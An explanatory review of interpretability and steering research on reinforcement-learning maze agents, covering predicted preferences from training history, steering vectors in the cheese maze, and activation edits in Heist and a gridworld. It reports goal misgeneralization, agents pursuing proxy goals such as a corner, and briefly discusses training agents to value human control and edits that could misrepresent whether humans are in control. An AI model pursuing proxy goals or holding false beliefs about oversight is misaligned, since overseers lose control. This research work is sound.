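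The mazes are 8×8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2, and each episode uses a new maze. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for each step that does not reach it. An episode ends after 200 steps if the agent has not reached the goal. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible objects.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps with PPO. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different red or black object. They left out blue goals in the second stage because blue and red each occupy a single colour channel and should behave symmetrically. This gave 12 one-stage agents and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, a second object that gives no reward, which brought the total to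 298.

For the separating tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and they recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

### Do the choices form a ranking?

An agent that has only ever met one object at a time could behave erratically when it faces two. Brown and Young tested for this with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each object gets a score V, and the predicted probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between the scores:

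$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to choosing A about 76% of the time, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. For the scores to fit, an agent that chooses a red cross over a blue cross 76% of the time, and a blue cross over a black ring 76% of the time, must choose the red cross over the black ring about 91% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers set the score for "reaching nothing" to zero, so a negative score means that the agent tends to leave the object alone.

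They divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three of the groups and used them to predict the fourth. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs (standard error 0.18 points), compared with 50% for guessing. This excludes near-ties, where the rates at which the agent chose the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

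Most of the agents' choices therefore fit a stable ranking, although the training reward did not require one. This test of coherence is fairly easy to pass, because a network that simply turned towards whatever looked most like a cross would also pass it.

### What the agents valued

Brown and Young measured the value of a single feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that have it. The score for "red", for example, is the average over red objects of every shape. They report three main patterns in the agents trained without distractors.

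Shape generally had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature. Black was the weakest, probably because the walls are also black. But an agent's ranking of features depended on the object it trained on. The agent that trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent that trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only weakly about diamonds. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value of another that was never part of the goal, an effect the researchers call feature confusion.

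Agents also kept values from the first stage of training. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, came to value crosses but still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, unlike an agent trained on the red cross alone. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more of the test objects.

Brown and Young's result shows that training on something else need not erase a value, but not that the value would survive if the agent kept acting on it without reward. The second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agent never had the chance to learn that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward. The agent in the corridor, by contrast, did reach its coin and get no reward.

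The third pattern concerns goals that share a feature. Brown and Young trained an agent on a red diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. The training curves suggest that this is because an agent that already goes to red things will also go to the red cross, so training has few errors left to correct. An agent's reward usually drops when the goal changes and then recovers quickly, but in some cases where the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued, the reward did not drop.

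This is another example of Byrnes's "Finders Keepers". Psychologists call it blocking. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young point out that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking. They also note that their results are consistent with loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to get worse at learning as they are trained. Plasticity loss alone seems an unlikely explanation, though. The researchers compared agents whose two goals shared a feature with agents whose goals did not, and both groups had the same amount of earlier training, so a general decline in learning would have affected both.

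Blocking makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross appeared in the second goal rather than the first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

### Turning a training history into a prediction

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences is called latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating the real network, which has 4.8 million weights, it simulates the training of a tiny imaginary agent described by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. These numbers are the latent variables, written together as w. (They have nothing to do with the latent states of a world model.)

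The value of an object g in this model is

$$v_g = \phi_g \cdot S w$$

where φ_g is a list of ten entries with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. S is a table of numbers called the saliency matrix. Its diagonal entries determine how readily each feature gains value, and the other entries allow for feature confusion. When the only object in the maze is g, the imaginary agent reaches it with probability

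$$p = \frac{e^{v_g}}{1+e^{v_g}}$$

and otherwise reaches nothing. Training adjusts w to increase the objective

$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is an entropy term, which is largest when p is one half and so discourages certainty. Without the entropy term, the value of the goal would keep growing throughout training. The two terms balance when v_g reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43 and a probability of about 81% of reaching the goal.

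The direction in which training moves the latent variables has a simple form when there is no distractor:

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v_g)\;p\,(1-p)\;S^{T}\phi_g$$

The last factor determines which latent variables change, and the other factors determine by how much. Blocking arises in the model because the factor (1 − τv_g) shrinks to zero as the object's value approaches 1/τ, whichever feature that value came from.

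A prediction then takes four steps:

1. Every latent variable starts at the same value. The fitted value is −0.372, which makes the untrained agent slightly unlikely to pursue anything.
2. The program takes 100 gradient steps on the first goal.
3. If there is a second stage, the program takes 100 more steps on the second goal, starting from where the first stage ended.
4. For any test pair, the program computes the values of the two objects, v_a and v_b. It predicts that the agent will reach a, b or neither in the proportions e^{v_a} : e^{v_b} : 1.

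An outer procedure compares these predictions with what the real agents did and adjusts S, τ and the starting value to reduce the error. S, τ and the starting value comprise 57 settings in total, which all the agents share. Only the training history and the test pair differ from one prediction to another.

Geometrically, if each stage of the model runs until the objective stops improving, training moves the latent variables by the shortest route to a point where the current goal has a value of 1/τ. So the imaginary agent changes only as much as the current task requires, and its other values stay roughly the same.

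### One step with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out feature confusion. Suppose τ is 0.5, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 2. Red has a saliency of 1, cross has a saliency of 2, and both latent variables start at 0.

The agent trains on a red cross whose value is initially 0, so p is 0.5 and the first three factors of the gradient multiply to 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With a step size of 1, the latent variable for red (saliency 1) rises by 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the one for cross (saliency 2) by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Each feature's value is its latent variable times its saliency, so red now has a value of 0.25 and cross has a value of 1. The red cross therefore has a value of 1.25, and the probability of reaching it has risen from 50% to 78%. A feature that is twice as salient gains four times as much value because saliency multiplies both the update to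 the latent variable and the latent variable's contribution to value.

If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red is worth 1.5 and diamond 0.5. The red cross is then worth 1.5 when the agent first meets it, because it is red. The three factors multiply to only 0.25 × 0.818 × 0.182, or about 0.037, so the first step adds about 0.15 to the value of cross, compared with 1 before.

If every stage runs to completion, the final values are as follows (the saliency of diamond, about 0.58, follows from the numbers already given):

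| Invented training history | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The last two agents trained on the same two objects for the same time, but one values crosses four times as much as the other. If blue and ring are worth 0 and each agent can choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the model predicts that the red-cross-only agent will reach the blue cross 67% of the time, the red ring 20% and neither 13%. For the agent that trained on the red diamond first, the figures for the two objects are reversed. Yet both agents value the red cross itself at 2, so they would look identical in their final training task.

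### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted proportions match the observed ones exactly. They compared their model with simpler versions, including one in which both stages happen at once and one with only the last stage.

| Predictor | Error when fitted to all agents | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents | Fitted without distractors, tested with distractors |
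|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.1513 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Both stages at once | 0.1534 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Last stage only | 0.2041 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

Any method that adds up the values of separate features has an error of at least 0.1247 on the full data, even if it fits those values to each agent individually, which takes 2,980 numbers. Latent policy gradients use 57 numbers and close almost 90% of the gap in error between assuming equal chances and that limit. When the researchers held out a quarter of the training histories, the error rose only slightly, to 0.1532.

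The model predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of clear cases. This figure partly reflects its ability to predict when an agent will reach either object. When Brown and Young removed the episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rest, accuracy fell to 79.03%. The lower figure better measures how well the model predicts relative preferences, and it is still higher than the 71.69% for the version that considers only the last stage.

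The middle column of the table shows the errors when the researchers fitted the model only to agents trained on a single goal, then used it to predict the behaviour of agents with two-stage histories. These errors were larger than on the full data, but about half as large as those from assuming equal chances.

The table also shows that ignoring the order of the stages barely increases the error on the full data. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a small share of the variation, and that their model may not fully capture them. The small share is less surprising given that order makes a large difference when the two goals share exactly one feature, which was true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors. The average over all agents therefore understates the effect of order for a designer whose two training goals overlap.

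Each of the 298 agents was trained with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories serve much as repeated runs would, which seems fair for averages over many agents. The argument is weaker for an individual agent, given how widely Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents differed. Some of the model's remaining error may come from the seed, and no predictor based only on training history could remove that part. Running each history ten times with different seeds would show how large it is.

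### Why colour led in one study and shape in the other

Brown and Young attribute shape's strong influence to convolutional networks, the standard type for images, which earlier research found to classify objects by shape more than colour. This cannot fully explain the result, because the agents in the line-and-gem test also used convolutional networks, and Scimeca and colleagues found colour ahead of shape in every architecture they tried on their simple images.

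The choice of colours probably explains part of the difference. A yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to use only one of them and then miss a line of the other colour in the test. Many apparent choices of colour over shape in that test may be failures to detect the line. Brown and Young's red and blue each use a single colour channel, which removes this ambiguity from training.

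The background colour also matters. On a black floor, a blue cross is invisible in the green channel. On a white floor, red and blue crosses would both appear in that channel as identical dark shapes, so an agent relying on it would appear to value shape. Neither study tested this, but training Brown and Young's agents on floors of different colours would.

The particular shapes also matter. Brown and Young's fitted model estimates how strongly each feature drives generalisation: 8.88 for cross, 6.14 for ring and 6.12 for plus, against 4.84 for blue and 4.52 for red. But diamond has only 3.50, below both colours, which fits the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond. If all their goals had been diamonds, Brown and Young might have concluded that colour matters more than shape. The line-and-gem test used a single pair of shapes, so its result could easily depend on that pair. There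 is no good reason to expect either colour or shape to matter more in general.

### What a designer could do with the predictor

The model's most direct use would be to compare training plans before running them. A designer could train a set of one-stage agents, which takes little compute, fit the model to their choices, and simulate many sequences of goals. The middle column of the table suggests that this could work at least for two-stage training. The designer could also use the predictions to find the test pairs on which two plans differ most, and run those tests first.

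The gradient also suggests how to choose distractors. Suppose the target concept is "cross", the training goal is a red cross, and all features are equally salient and start at zero. Without a distractor, the first step raises red and cross by the same amount. With a red ring as a distractor, the imaginary agent has a one-third chance each of reaching the cross, the ring or neither. The step then raises cross twice as much as red, because red is now also a feature of an object that gives no reward, and it pushes ring below zero. Varying the confound is a familiar remedy, but the gradient also provides an estimate of how strongly a given variation will act.

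Blocking is a reason to train the target concept early, before the agent values anything that could substitute for it. Suppose an agent already values human approval, and its developers then train it in situations where keeping humans in control always earns approval. If the maze results carry over, the agent could do well from the first episode and learn very little about control. If reward didn't drop at the start of the new stage, that would be a bad sign, even though it would look like success to most developers.

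The method is hard to use for such concepts because it needs a list of features. Brown and Young knew that every object was a colour plus a shape because they had drawn the objects that way. If a designer left "approval" off the list, the predictions could not show that approval was the agent's real goal. Brown and Young also assumed that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which they acknowledge may fail for goals with a more complex structure. Human control is probably one of these, since being able to switch a system off is worth little to people who do not know what the system is doing.

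## The cheese maze: finding and moving a goal inside a trained network

Brown and Young could predict an agent's choices from its training history without looking inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues instead searched one trained agent's network for a representation of its goal, then tried to move that goal by activation steering.

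The agent is a mouse in the same kind of cheese maze that Nait El Barj and Sautory used. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks to control the mouse, using PPO, for their work on goal misgeneralization. Each network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which compute each number from a small patch of the layer before. At every step the network receives a 64×64-pixel image of the whole maze, and it has no memory of earlier steps. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner. The 15 networks differ in where the cheese appeared during training, and Mini and colleagues mainly studied the one trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares.

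When the cheese can be anywhere, this mouse behaves inconsistently. It goes to the cheese in some mazes and heads for the top right corner in others, in one case when it was only three squares from the cheese. Occasionally it settles somewhere else.

"Go to the corner" therefore does not fully describe what the network learned. That goal would not have been enough in training either, because the cheese could be on any open square of a 25-square region, and a mouse that only went to the corner would often have missed it. A commenter made this point on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), the blog post that first described the team's results. On this view, the network learned several goals that become active in different situations, and some of them would not have earned full reward alone.

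### When the mouse goes for the cheese

To find out what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or to the top right corner, Mini and colleagues recorded its behaviour in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the maze had a decision square, a fork where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate.

The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. The researchers compared this with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. It was right 82.4% of the time on mazes they had held back, using only three distances:

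- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance between cheese and corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. In one maze in the blog post, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it doesn't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from it.

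The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the surprising factor, because the mouse has to follow the corridors. Cheese just behind a wall may be twenty steps away, and an agent that maximised discounted reward would take only the steps into account. Mini and colleagues infer that visual closeness to cheese activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin, and they are more cautious about this factor than about the number of steps. The two distances are strongly correlated, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When they ran the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, the effect of straight-line distance was zero in three and reversed in one.

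### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The activations in each convolutional layer form a stack of grids called channels, and each grid roughly keeps the layout of the picture. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. The team found eleven such channels by eye.

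Setting channel 55 to zero slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's tendency to seek cheese, which showed that the rest of the network used it. To find out what information the channels passed on, the team used a resampling test:

1. Run the network on a maze and note its most probable move at the decision square.
2. Run it on a second maze that has different walls but cheese in the same place, and save the activations of the eleven channels.
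3. Run the first maze again with the saved activations written over its own, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
4. Do the same with saved activations from a maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the channels pass on only the position of the cheese, the swap in step 3 should change nothing, while the swap in step 4 should often change the move. Across 200 mazes, the step 3 swap, with the cheese in the same place, changed the most probable move in 11% of cases. The step 4 swap, with the cheese in a different place, changed it in 40%. These channels therefore contribute mostly, though not quite entirely, information about the cheese's position when the agent is at a fork.

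A second measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the change was 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with it in a random place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Even with the cheese in the same place, overwriting the cheese channels changed the action probabilities more than overwriting the random ones did, which would be odd if the cheese channels encoded only the cheese's position. The researchers suspect that they had picked channels with large effects in general. The average also gives no extra weight to the few squares where the mouse has a real choice, so the result at those decision squares is probably more informative.

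### Redirecting the mouse with one number

If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, writing a false position into them should send the mouse to the wrong place. The team set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. In many mazes, the mouse then ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

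To measure how well this worked, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. If the direct path to a square takes t steps, with action a_i in situation s_i, their score for the path is

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i|s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step. It allows a fair comparison of long and short paths, but it is not the chance of reaching the target. If each step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the chance of following the whole path without a wrong move is 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%.

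The average score in 13×13 mazes was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised it to 0.695. On that ten-step path, this increase would double the chance of a perfect walk, to about 2.6%. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the team did not find.

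The location of the target made a large difference. Squares on the path from the bottom left to the top right corner were easy to target, since the mouse tends to go that way anyway. With the seven most effective channels edited, the average score was roughly 0.9 for squares on this path but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. The edit still raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network. In the comments on the blog post, a member of the team guessed that the mouse could be sent towards the top left about 50% of the time and towards the bottom right about 14% of the time, but had not calculated the figures.

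When the edit failed, the mouse usually went to the top right corner instead, and in some mazes its most probable path did not change. Larger mazes also had lower average scores. The researchers had chosen +5.5 by trying different values on a single maze, so another value might work better in other mazes.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The team's first successful edit had been cruder and did not require anyone to understand the channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without, with the mouse on its starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector, which they call the cheese vector:

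$$c = \text{activations with cheese} - \text{activations without cheese}$$

They then added αc to the activations at the same layer on every later step, where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it. The blog post illustrates the calculation with an imaginary layer with only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). If the activations are (4, 3) after the mouse moves, subtracting the vector gives (3, 2), and the remaining layers compute the next move from those numbers.

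On the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations the network would have in the same maze without cheese. Elsewhere it may not, because the activations also depend on the mouse's position. Still, across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the effect wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

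Adding the cheese vector, however, did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network can detect cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would signal to the later layers that there is no cheese there, but adding it would give them no new information because they already detect the cheese.

This explanation predicts that a cheese vector from one maze will work in another if the cheese is in the same place. It did, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. In many mazes, subtracting the vector also had the same effect on the mouse's behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture. In a few it did not, so the explanation is incomplete.

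The second steering vector, the top-right vector, was based on Grietzer's observation that the mouse was more strongly attracted to the top right when the maze had an open path to the extreme corner. In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner, who supervised the project, describes how he opened such a path in a maze, ran the network on the altered and original versions, and subtracted the original's activations from the altered version's. Adding the resulting vector drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it would normally have stopped short.

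In one maze, adding half the top-right vector had a small effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Adding twenty times the vector ruined the mouse's navigation. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, which Turner could not explain. When the team added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The top-right vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from. But when Turner took it from a small maze and added it in a large one, the mouse navigated competently to the middle. The game surrounds small mazes with extra wall to fill the picture, so the top right corner of a small maze is close to the middle of the image. This vector may also represent a place in the picture rather than a general goal of reaching the corner.

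### The recorded predictions

The project was partly a test of shard theory, which holds that reinforcement learning gives an agent several values, or "shards", each active in situations like those where it earned reward. To guard against hindsight bias, the team members wrote down predictions as they worked. Before they published their results, Turner (as TurnTrout) also posted questions for readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023).

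The team reported how several of its own predictions turned out:

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters even after allowing for steps | No figure given | Supported, but weakly |
| The farther the fork is from the corner, the less likely the mouse is to choose the cheese | No figure given | The first regression showed the opposite, which the team later judged a statistical artefact |
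| The first attempt at a top-right vector will work | 30% | It worked |
| The cheese vector will work on at least 7 of the other 14 networks | 80% | It worked on 12 and was ambiguous on one; the last never went out of its way for cheese |

Turner also recorded a 60% chance that such edits would work on language models. He lowered this to 35% when his attempts to find other vectors for the mouse failed, then raised it to 65% after further results. He made no prediction about moving the positive activation in channel 55 before trying it.

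These outcomes are respectable, but they are weak evidence for shard theory in particular, because someone who had never heard of it could have made the same predictions. Five readers gave a view on whether the network would have a single goal, and four thought it unlikely. One of the four also expected straight-line distance to matter more than distance along the corridors, based on how convolutional networks learn. This reader had talked to the team about its results and warned that the answers might be slightly influenced by this.

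The steering results were harder to predict. TurnTrout had asked whether editing at most 0.01% of the activations could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least three quarters of mazes. Readers' estimates of the probability ranged from 1% to 40%. The team's published scores do not answer the question as posed, but they show that a single activation has far more influence than most of these readers expected.

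### Where the misgeneralization enters

The eleven channels respond to the cheese even when the mouse ignores it, so they do not explain why the mouse goes to the corner. Another researcher looked for the cause in the last convolutional layer, shortly before the network chooses a move. The researcher compared two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and looked for channels whose activations differed greatly between them.

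In mazes like those used in training, the sum of channel 121's activations was high when the route to the cheese led up, as was the sum of channel 73's when the route led right.

The researcher then looked at decision squares where the total for channel 121 was above 30. When the cheese was in its training region, it was almost always up from these squares, and the mouse went up. When the cheese was elsewhere, it was usually in another direction, but the mouse still went up about 95% of the time. So the final layers reacted to the channel as they had in training. The error came from earlier in the network, where something now activated the channel for the route to the corner.

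Setting channel 121 to zero confirmed that it influences the mouse. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the edit raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The researcher chose that corner because the mouse rarely needs to go up to reach it. The result shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. It doesn't show that the edit corrected the mouse's goal, because the same edit would probably make the mouse worse at finding cheese in the top left.

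Nobody has yet explained why the channel responds to the corner route. The researcher guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then learned to find cheese once there. Once it could find the cheese every time, the older habit would not have lowered its reward, so training would have left the habit in place. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents kept values from their first stage of training.

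### A goal or a belief about the cheese

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network contains goal representations that are spread over many channels and can be redirected. A commenter on the blog post questioned whether channel 55 is part of a goal, since it could instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Changing the channel would then redirect the mouse without changing its goal, just as someone falsely told that their keys are in the kitchen will go there because they still want their keys.

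Most of the evidence fits this reading. The cheese vector works only when the cheese is in roughly the same place, whereas an edit that changed how much the mouse wanted cheese should work wherever the cheese was. Subtracting the vector is usually equivalent to hiding the cheese, and the mouse tends to ignore a false cheese signal in the same regions where it ignores real cheese.

One of the team's two replies was that the channels seem to feed different cheese-seeking computations. For example, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 influences the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. But a network with several cheese detectors, each useful in different places, might behave in the same way.

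The other, more philosophical reply was that any motivation must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations. If "cheese-seeking motivation" means a mechanism that draws the mouse towards a place, normally wherever the cheese is, then changing that place redirects the motivation. This argument is somewhat persuasive for such a simple agent, because its network may have no separate parts for belief and desire.

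The difference matters for installing a value, though. Byrnes's plan is to raise the value of a concept while keeping the agent's beliefs accurate. If the concept were human control, the equivalent of the channel 55 edit would make a system represent humans as in control when they are not.

A maze with two kinds of object would allow a better test. If an edit made the mouse pursue a gem instead of cheese, wherever the two were placed, it would have changed more than the position the mouse heads for. Another commenter suggested subtracting the cheese vector at different layers. Doing this at the input would erase the cheese from the picture, and the commenter expected similar results in layers that were still interpreting the image. The layer where this stopped working might be where the network starts to plan its route.

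The commenter who raised the question of belief also doubted that this kind of edit would control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans could respond to a false belief in many ways, so developers could not reliably predict what it would do. The team member who replied agreed that redirecting an AGI in this way was probably impractical, and was more interested in using the mouse to study how training produces goals.

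## Heist and the two-route gridworld: where maze-style steering falls short

The mouse in the cheese maze had only one kind of object to pursue. A master's student at the University of Cape Town, who summarised the work in a 2026 post, studied an agent with four objects to choose between. Edits like those used on the mouse worked much less well on this agent, although a cruder edit was effective.

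### Three keys and a gem

The agent plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the cheese maze. It must reach a gem behind up to three locked doors, which it opens by collecting blue, green and red keys in that order. The researcher trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels. The network had five convolutional layers instead of the mouse's fifteen, so there was less to inspect, and it still mastered the game.

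For most of the tests, the researcher built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. It had learned an order that is useful only when there are locks to open. Similarly, the agent in Keys and Chests kept collecting keys that no longer opened anything.

### The same channels for every object

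To find out how the network represents its current target, the researcher had the agent walk through a T-shaped maze once. At each step, the researcher made four versions of the picture, differing only in the object at the end of the arm, and recorded each channel's average activation for every version.

The same channels responded to all four objects, at a different level for each, although the cheese-tracking channels that Mini and colleagues found might have suggested a separate channel for each object, such as one for the blue key and another for the green key. During the walk, the four levels rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the four pictures were identical apart from one object. The steady gap between the levels is more informative, since it means the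 size of the activation depends on which object is there.

Each channel might still mix several signals that a better tool could separate, so the researcher trained sparse autoencoders. These are networks that re-express a layer's activations using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. If the network had a separate signal for each object, some of these units should have isolated those signals, but the units showed the same shared pattern as the original channels.

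### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the size of the activations encodes the target, changing it might redirect the agent. The researcher added the same number to every activation in the fourth layer and ran the agent in the cross-shaped maze. With +4.8 added, the agent went for the green key in 94% of runs. With −5.8, it went for the red key in 52%, the highest rate the researcher achieved for that key in that layer. The agent could still navigate, but at the largest shifts it more often failed to collect anything.

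Other layers responded differently. Adding just 0.30 throughout the second layer sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs. Shifting the first layer sent it to the gem in up to 50% of runs, compared with 12% for the second layer and 3% for the fourth. The researcher found these values by trying many, and it is hard to predict which target a given value will send the agent to.

The likely explanation is that adding a positive number to the whole fourth layer makes its activations resemble those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and is on its way to the green one. In one channel of that layer, strongly negative values cover the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the values around it rise to nearly zero, so the channel's average increases from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

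If this explanation is right, the edit is more like a false belief about how far the game has progressed than a new preference for green keys. But the explanation is incomplete, because if a higher average always meant a later stage, larger positive shifts should send the agent to the red key and then the gem. In the fourth layer, the agent instead went to the red key under a negative shift. The researcher suspects some kind of wraparound effect but is not sure.

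Each object's position within its arm varied between trials, but if the object always stayed in the same arm, the shift might be pushing the agent towards that arm rather than towards the object. Swapping the objects between arms would test this.

### Erasing the places still to visit

To test the negative regions, the researcher set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which should remove the signal that those arms are worth visiting. The walls stayed the same, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm every time. The researcher also shuffled the objects, and the agent still avoided the zeroed arms whichever objects they contained. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behavior.

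This edit very reliably steers the agent to a chosen place, but it does not raise the value the agent gives to green keys in general, which a designer who wanted to install that value would need. To send the agent to the green key, someone would have to find the key in each new maze and zero the activations everywhere else.

The zeroing test is the best evidence in the study that the network uses the mechanism, because zero is within the normal range of activations. Many of the other edits pushed activations well outside that range. For example, when the researcher set one channel to a high value at a single location, most of the values that redirected the agent were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Such an edit may work through a quirk of the weights that has no effect in ordinary play. Shifting a whole layer may also work through a different mechanism from the one the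 network normally uses to choose a target.

The study covers one game and one small network, and most of the results come from a single saved copy of that network. The pattern of negative regions also appeared in copies from other points in training, but the roles of particular channels changed. Given how much the random seed affected the coloured-shape agents, another training run might produce a completely different arrangement.

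### Two routes to the same goal

In Heist, the researcher found the useful shifts by trial and error. Contrastive steering methods are meant to avoid this by calculating an edit from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) tested several of these methods on one of the simplest choices an agent can face.

Their gridworld is three by three, with the centre square blocked. The agent starts in the middle of the left column and has to reach the middle of the right column. It can go round the top or the bottom, and either route takes four moves. The researchers trained a small policy only to reach the goal, so it had no reason to favour a route, and it took the top one 43% of the time. They then tried to make it prefer the top route, and separately the bottom one, without changing its weights.

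They adapted three existing methods, treating successful episodes along the wanted route as positive examples and successful episodes along the other route as negative ones:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples and adds the difference while the agent runs.
- Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, introduced a filter that keeps the patterns of activation typical of the positive examples and weakens those typical of the negative ones.
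- K-Steer, from *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), trains a classifier to recognise behaviours from a network's activations, then nudges the activations towards whatever the classifier associates with the wanted behaviour. Its developers built it for language models.

The table shows how often the agent took the wanted route. The last two rows cover the researchers' own method and fine-tuning, which changes the policy's weights by further training.

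| Method | Top route, when steering to the top | Bottom route, when steering to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| CAA | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

None of the three contrastive methods did much better than adding random numbers.

### Why the contrast vanishes at the fork

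The policy is a feed-forward network with no memory, so its activations depend only on what it currently observes. On the starting square, it observes the same thing whether it is about to go up or down. If h is the resulting set of activations, an example of the top route and an example of the bottom route both have activations h at the fork, and their difference is

$$h^{+} - h^{-} = h - h = 0$$

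The one step where the agent chooses a route therefore contributes nothing to the contrast. CAA averages over every step of an episode, so its vector is not zero, but the whole difference comes from later squares. The vector describes being in the top row rather than the bottom row, which is a consequence of the choice.

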